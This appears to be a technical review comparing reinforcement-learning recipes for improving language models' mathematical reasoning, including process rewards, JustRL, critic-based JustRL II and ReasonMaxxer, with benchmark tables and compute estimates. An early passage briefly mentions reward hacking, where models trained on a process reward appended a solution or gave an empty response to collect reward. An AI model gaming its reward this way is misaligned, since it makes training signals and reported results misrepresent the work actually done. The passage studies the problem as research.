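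Process rewards can also help in zero-variance groups, where all outcomes are tied. PROGRS, like PURE, adds its process score to the outcome advantage, so it can still rank the responses in these groups. LongPAS can't, because it multiplies an advantage that is already zero. Ties are more common in small groups. At a success rate of 90%, only 34% of groups of 4 contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 57% of groups of 8. PROGRS lost only 1.2 points when it used 4 responses instead of 8. This may be because step scores make up for tied outcomes, but the researchers didn't test a version that used step scores only in tied groups. Prakash and Buvanesh found that a non-zero step reward may not be enough on problems that a model never solves.

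The case for judging steps is strongest when there is no final answer to check, as with a proof written in ordinary language. Such tasks have no automatic outcome reward, so a PRM could be useful there even if it adds little on competition problems. Rahman and colleagues' method is a candidate because it needs no known answers. But they tested it only on problems with checkable answers, and they used those answers to detect reward hacking. Without them, hacks such as an appended solution or an empty response would be much harder to notice.

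### Dense feedback in large-model recipes

Several developers of large models now get dense feedback from a teacher model instead of a PRM. Among the 2026 recipes described earlier, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, *Motif 3* and *Solar Open 2* do this through on-policy distillation. The method avoids two of DeepSeek's objections, because it needs neither a rule for dividing reasoning into steps nor a label for each step. It also discourages padding, since the student gains nothing from text that the teacher would be unlikely to write. *Motif 3*'s reinforcement learning gives partial credit to the response as a whole, not to individual steps.

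These choices are only weak evidence against PRMs. The developers use distillation to combine or restore skills for which they already have teachers, whereas a PRM is meant to help a model learn something new. The largest model in the controlled comparisons above has 30 billion parameters, compared with *Solar Open 2*'s 250 billion, so these public experiments do not directly test DeepSeek's verdict on the compute PRMs require at large scale.

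## Single-stage training with fixed settings compared with complex recipes

He, Qu and colleagues tested how well training goes without most of the parts of a complex recipe, which removing only one part doesn't show. Their recipe, JustRL, has one stage, fixed settings and an outcome reward. On mathematics tests, it scored slightly higher than two of the best complex recipes for models of the same size. The researchers also claim a saving in compute, but it depends on how they counted compute.

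### The JustRL recipe

JustRL is standard GRPO with clip-higher. He, Qu and colleagues applied it to two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses, and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B was already much better at mathematics. Both runs used these settings throughout:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training problems | *DAPO*'s 17,000, unfiltered |
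| Problems per step | 256 |
| Responses per problem | 8 |
| Updates per batch | 4 |
| Length limit | 1,000 tokens for the problem, 15,000 for the response |
| Clipping limits | 0.8 and 1.28 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus | None |

The reward comes from *DAPO*'s answer checker, which follows simple rules and rejects some correct answers written in an unexpected format. The prompt only asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

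Each run took about 15 days on 32 A800 processors, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours, so a simple recipe can still require a lot of compute. The run from the DeepSeek model lasted 4,380 steps and trained on each problem about 66 times. The compute required also explains why the researchers didn't test every technique they left out. In a talk about the work, He and colleagues counted more than ten techniques and estimated that each ablation would take two weeks on 32 processors, so ten in a row would take 20 weeks.

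Training was stable, and the reward curve was noisy but had no long plateaus or sudden drops. The average reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4, so the share of correct responses rose from about 20% to 70%. Responses shrank from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 by step 1,000. The recipe has no explicit length penalty, but its length limit probably contributed to this decrease.

### Scores on nine mathematics tests

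The researchers gave each model 4 attempts per problem on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, and 32 on the other six tests. Responses could be up to 32,000 tokens long. A small language model helped judge the answers, since simple rules can miss correct ones. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The first three score columns are for models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the last three are for those trained from OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B.

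| Test | Start | ProRL-V2 | JustRL | Start | QuestA | JustRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.9 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 58.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 38.8 | 48.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.8 | 88.8 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| MATH-500 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Minerva Math | 34.7 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.0 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 76.6 |
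| HMMT 2025 | 13.4 | 19.4 | 22.0 | 30.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 30.9 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| CMIMC 2025 | 12.9 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 30.1 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Average | 37.65 | 53.08 | 54.87 | 56.74 | 63.81 | 64.32 |

JustRL averages 1.8 points higher than ProRL-V2, Nvidia's recipe with scheduled resets and length penalties. It scores higher on seven of the nine tests, and about a third of its lead in the average comes from BRUMO. JustRL also averages 0.5 points higher than QuestA, which adds partial solutions as hints, but without OlympiadBench both models average 62.8%.

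BroRL, which continues training ProRL-V2's model with 512 responses per problem, scores 57.5% on AIME 2024, compared with JustRL's 52.6%. Its developers reported scores on only five of the nine tests. JustRL averages 1.1 points higher on those five, but only because of OlympiadBench, where it scores 68.0% and BroRL 61.5%. That gap may come from differences in how the models were evaluated. He, Qu and colleagues measured 67.8% for ProRL-V2, BroRL's starting model, and further training probably didn't lower that score by six points. They couldn't test BroRL in the same way because its developers hadn't released the model.

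The recipes also used different training data. ProRL-V2 trained on four other kinds of task as well as mathematics, so a comparison on mathematics alone favours JustRL. QuestA used worked solutions from a much stronger model. The scores show that a simple recipe can match these complex ones, but adding their extra parts to JustRL, on the same data, might still improve it.

### The plateau after 4,380 steps

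He and colleagues continued the run from the DeepSeek model for another 480 steps.

| Step | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,380 | 52.6% | 38.8% | 54.87% |
| 4,520 | 51.2% | 37.7% | 54.43% |
| 4,720 | 52.5% | 38.0% | 54.27% |
| 4,860 | 54.1% | 38.4% | 54.62% |

The nine-test average didn't improve. JustRL points out that the AIME 2024 score was highest at the end, but it had earlier fallen by 1.5 points and recovered, so a gain of that size means little. The nine-test average varied by 0.6 points across these checkpoints, so JustRL's 0.5-point lead over QuestA is too small to count as a difference. Its lead over ProRL-V2 holds at every checkpoint. Scores could vary more between separate training runs than between checkpoints of the same run.

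He et al. suggest that the plateau may be this model's ceiling without additional techniques, or that the model may just need more training. The small problem set may also be a cause, because the remaining problems may teach the model little after 66 passes. It is also unclear whether an additional technique would help at this point. BroRL addressed a similar plateau in ProRL-V2 and gained 1.3 points on mathematics with larger groups and batches.

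### How much compute JustRL saved

He and colleagues estimate the compute budget by multiplying the number of steps, the problems per step, the responses per problem and the length limit. For JustRL's run from the DeepSeek model, this gives

4,380 × 256 × 8 × 16,000 ≈ 144 billion tokens

For recipes with dynamic sampling, they double the result because they assume that the software discards half the responses. The table shows their estimates recalculated with and without that assumption.

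| Recipe | Tokens, none discarded | Tokens, half discarded | Responses used in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 22 billion | no dynamic sampling | 1.8 million |
| ProRL-V2 | 138 billion | 275 billion | 16.4 million |
| BroRL, including ProRL-V2 | 338 billion | 676 billion | 28.9 million |
| JustRL from the DeepSeek model | 144 billion | no dynamic sampling | 9.0 million |
| QuestA | 131 billion | 262 billion | 4.1 million |
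| JustRL from the Nemotron model | 113 billion | no dynamic sampling | 7.0 million |

The claim that JustRL used half as much compute as ProRL-V2 is based on token counts of 144 billion and 275 billion. The second figure assumes that ProRL-V2 discarded half of its responses. If it discarded none, its total would be 138 billion, slightly less than JustRL's. The assumption is reasonable, since BroRL reports that only 41% of responses were kept when training of ProRL-V2's model continued with groups of 16. But the rate changes as a model improves, and the 41% was measured only at the end of a long sequence of runs.

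The paper lists DeepScaleR's budget as 2.2 billion tokens, but its formula gives 22 billion, so JustRL used about 6.5 times as many tokens, not 65 times. In processor time, the ratio is about three, since DeepScaleR took 3,800 hours on similar processors. JustRL finished 10 points ahead on the nine tests, but based on the token counts, it had used DeepScaleR's whole budget by about step 670. The final scores don't show which recipe was better with equal token budgets.

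All these figures are calculated as if every response reached the length limit. JustRL's responses were much shorter for most of the run, so the model wrote about 40 billion tokens, not 144 billion. The assumption distorts the comparison with QuestA most, because QuestA's limit was twice JustRL's, which doubles its estimated budget even if its responses were no longer than JustRL's. With responses of equal average length, JustRL would have written 14% fewer tokens than QuestA if QuestA discarded half its responses, and 72% more if QuestA discarded none.

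ProRL-V2's updates used 16.4 million responses, compared with JustRL's 9.0 million. Counting responses instead of tokens makes JustRL's saving look larger, because ProRL-V2 ran most of its steps under a limit of 8,000 tokens. JustRL probably needed less training than ProRL-V2 to reach this mathematics score, although part of ProRL-V2's training was on other subjects. Unlike QuestA, JustRL doesn't need a stronger model to write solutions, but the evidence for any other saving over QuestA is weak.

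### Two additions that lowered the score

He, Qu and colleagues tested two common additions on the DeepSeek model in two runs of more than 3,000 steps each. One run added *DAPO*'s graded penalty for long responses, which applies to the last 4,000 tokens before the limit. The other added the same penalty and replaced the answer checker with DeepScaleR's more lenient one.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 plateau | Entropy |
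|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 55% | 1.2–1.4 |
| With length penalty | 50% | 0.5–0.6 |
| With length penalty and lenient checker | 45% | 0.5–0.6 |

The scores separated only after about 2,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the harm. Responses ended at 3,500 to 4,500 tokens in all three runs, but they shortened sooner with the penalty. The researchers argue that the penalty made the model settle on short responses before it had explored enough. This fits the entropy curves, though the experiment doesn't show that low entropy caused the lower score.

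Entropy can't explain the further loss from the lenient checker, because it was about the same in both modified runs. He, Qu and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that a strict checker gives fewer perfect scores, so more groups contain a mixture of rewards. For example, if all 8 responses are correct but the strict checker rejects one for its format, the group still produces an update, whereas a lenient checker would give all 8 the same reward and produce no update. But the strict checker's update would teach formatting rather than mathematics. The other explanation is that having to format answers precisely leads the model to reason more carefully, but the experiment doesn't test this.

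The lenient checker may also have a different effect without the length penalty, since the researchers never tested it alone. Each variant had only one run, and 5 points on AIME 2024 is 1.5 problems out of 30. *DAPO* gained 3 points from the same kind of penalty on a much larger model, so the penalty's effect seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. He, Qu and colleagues didn't test curricula, temperature schedules or reference resets, and they acknowledge some of these might improve JustRL.

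### When the simple recipe stalled

In 2026, the MiniCPM RL Team, which develops the small MiniCPM models, followed up JustRL with *JustRL II*. The team tried a similar recipe on a slightly larger model with much longer responses. The starting model had about 2 billion parameters and had already learned to reason at length. The baseline used GRPO with 8 responses per problem, but differed from JustRL in using dynamic sampling, about 100,000 problems from three collections, and a length limit of 128,000 tokens.

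Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 61% to 74% in the first 150 steps, then did not improve over the next 250. Average response length grew from 30,000 tokens to about 50,000 between steps 100 and 200. The share of responses that reached the length limit rose from around 1% to 6–8%, and repetition became more common. Between 55% and 70% of groups had zero variance, so the model generated about two to three responses for every one it trained on.

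Responses grew longer in this experiment but shorter in JustRL. A limit of 15,000 tokens puts strong pressure on a model to shorten its responses when they start at 7,000–8,000 tokens. A limit of 128,000 tokens puts little pressure on length when only 1% of responses reach it. JustRL's stability may therefore depend partly on its short limit, though the two experiments also used different models and data.

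The team blamed two problems for the plateau. The training data contained wrong answers and problems of unsuitable difficulty, and GRPO gave the same advantage to every token in a response tens of thousands of tokens long. The full recipe, which OpenBMB's *JustRL-II-base-model* summarizes, therefore makes these changes:

- It checks that problems are solvable, compares their answers with independent solutions by strong models, and removes problems that the starting model solves 8 times out of 8. This leaves 32,412 problems.
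- It adds a critic, another name for PPO's value model, which estimates the chance of success at every token.
- It adds a control on overlong responses that applies only near the end of the allowed length.

In its simplest form, a critic gives each token an advantage equal to the final reward minus the estimated chance of success at that point. If the estimate is 0.3 early in a correct response and 0.8 near the end, the advantages there are +0.7 and +0.2. Estimates closer to the end can also replace some of the final reward:

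Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in estimated success from one token to the next, and the last δ includes the actual reward. A λ below 1 reduces noise but also weakens the reward's influence on early tokens. With λ at 0.999 and a response of 30,000 tokens, the last δ has a weight of about 10⁻¹³ at the first token. Raising λ to 1 − 1/30,000 increases that weight to 0.37. JustRL II therefore adjusts λ to the length of the response.

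The full recipe reached 81% on AIME 2025 by step 334, 7 points above the baseline. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the critic. The team says the baseline trained on the original 100,000 problems, but also says both runs in its main comparison used the same data. If they did, better data can't explain the gap. The control on overlong responses could still contribute, especially since length and repetition both grew in the baseline.

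*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) suggests when a critic is worth training. PPO generally led with small batches, while GRPO often caught up or overtook it with larger ones. The batch size GRPO needed grew with the number of actions that share one reward. At small compute budgets, PPO did better even when the compute used to train its critic was included, but at large budgets GRPO matched PPO with less compute. These results fit the two experiments, since JustRL II's responses were about ten times as long as JustRL's. But the study used only one starting model in each language model setting.

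A critic can also replace the group of responses. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and matched or exceeded a group-based baseline. Their recipe adds a critic and several rules for training it, but needs only one response per problem. The critic can be given the reference answer, since only the model being trained has to work without it. The number of parts in a recipe is a poor measure of its complexity, because adding one part can make another unnecessary.

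### What developers added to JustRL

The model card for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* describes reinforcement learning on *DAPO*'s problems, inspired by JustRL but with two stages that have different length limits. OpenBMB also trained separate teachers for mathematics, programming, writing and other skills, then merged them through on-policy distillation. Together, reinforcement learning and distillation raised the average score by about 16 points and cut the share of responses that reached the token limit by about 29 percentage points. The model card doesn't compare the two stages with a single one, so it doesn't show whether the extra stage was necessary.

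OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B* describes the next model, which uses JustRL II's critic and merges 16 specialists. That model scores 86.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 62.9% for the better JustRL model. JustRL's results therefore describe small models from 2025, not the limits of the strongest models, even among small ones. The 24-point gap is weak evidence about the two reinforcement learning recipes, because the newer model has 2.5 billion parameters and had much more fine-tuning. The starting model for JustRL II scored about 61% before any reinforcement learning, nearly as high as JustRL's better model scored after it.

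Distilling the JustRL model from a higher-scoring teacher doesn't necessarily improve it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) took the JustRL model trained from the DeepSeek model and distilled it with that starting model as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the JustRL model. The paper concludes that a teacher must offer something beyond what the student has already learned. Adding a distillation stage to a simple recipe can therefore undo the earlier training.

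### ReasonMaxxer

An even simpler approach would drop the repeated cycle of generating responses and updating the model. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) claim that their method, ReasonMaxxer, matches full reinforcement learning at about a thousandth of the cost. The method is based on their finding that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's choices.

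One comparison covered four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, the two models in a pair ranked different next tokens first at only 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens. The disagreements occurred mainly where the base model was uncertain, with entropy about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

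The researchers then let each base model write a solution but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, while random replacements didn't help. The exact match is unsurprising because both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing every differing token produces the trained model's own response. A more informative test replaced tokens only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold. This matched the trained model in one of the four pairs and came close in another, though it still relied on the trained model to choose the replacements.

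ReasonMaxxer learns those choices from the base model's own attempts:

1. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 150 mathematics problems.
2. The software keeps 50 problems with both correct and incorrect responses, which gives 1,000 responses.
3. It computes advantages with GRPO's formula and marks the positions where the base model's entropy is high.
4. Training makes tokens at those positions more probable in correct responses and less probable in incorrect ones. Elsewhere, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model.

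Training goes through the responses once and changes only a small set of added parameters. Akgül and colleagues call this method free of reinforcement learning, but it still uses verifiable rewards and group advantages. The main difference from usual reinforcement learning is that the model never generates new responses after an update. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the estimated cost of training.

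| Starting model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 40.6% ($4,600) | 47.6% ($4) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.9% | 35.6% ($2,268) | 40.1% ($4) |

(Where the paper lists several models trained by reinforcement learning, the table shows the one with the highest average.)

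ReasonMaxxer's results on the three Qwen2.5 models are impressive for the cost, falling within about a point of the best alternative. Its larger lead of 7 points on Qwen3-4B is less convincing because all of it comes from AMC 2023, where the model trained by reinforcement learning scored only 5.0%, compared with 21.6% before training. Such a low score suggests a problem with the prompt, the response length or how the software extracted the answers. Akgül and colleagues used the same prompt for every model in a family, which favours ReasonMaxxer if the other models were trained with different prompts.

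The last row doesn't show that ReasonMaxxer could replace JustRL. Both start from the same DeepSeek model, but Akgül and colleagues measured its accuracy on MATH-500 before training as 43.6%, while He, Qu and colleagues measured 84.9%. ReasonMaxxer raised accuracy from 43.6% to 66.2%, still well below 84.9%. Akgül and colleagues' prompt asked for a concise solution, which may have lowered the score of a model that normally reasons at length. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to finish or format answers.

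ReasonMaxxer's comparisons don't include JustRL or ProRL, and some of its baselines were much shorter than those runs. The cheapest baseline on Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted about 100 steps. A single pass over fixed responses might match the early gains from reinforcement learning but not the gains from a run of thousands of steps. A long run can train the model on responses that the original model would almost never have written.

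*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on *DAPO*'s problems with plain GRPO and a constant learning rate, and kept the checkpoints with the best validation scores, which came from steps 320 to 500. It also studied positions where the trained and original models disagree. Training ReasonMaxxer from the same original models and comparing it with these checkpoints and with much longer runs would show whether its advantage is confined to early progress.
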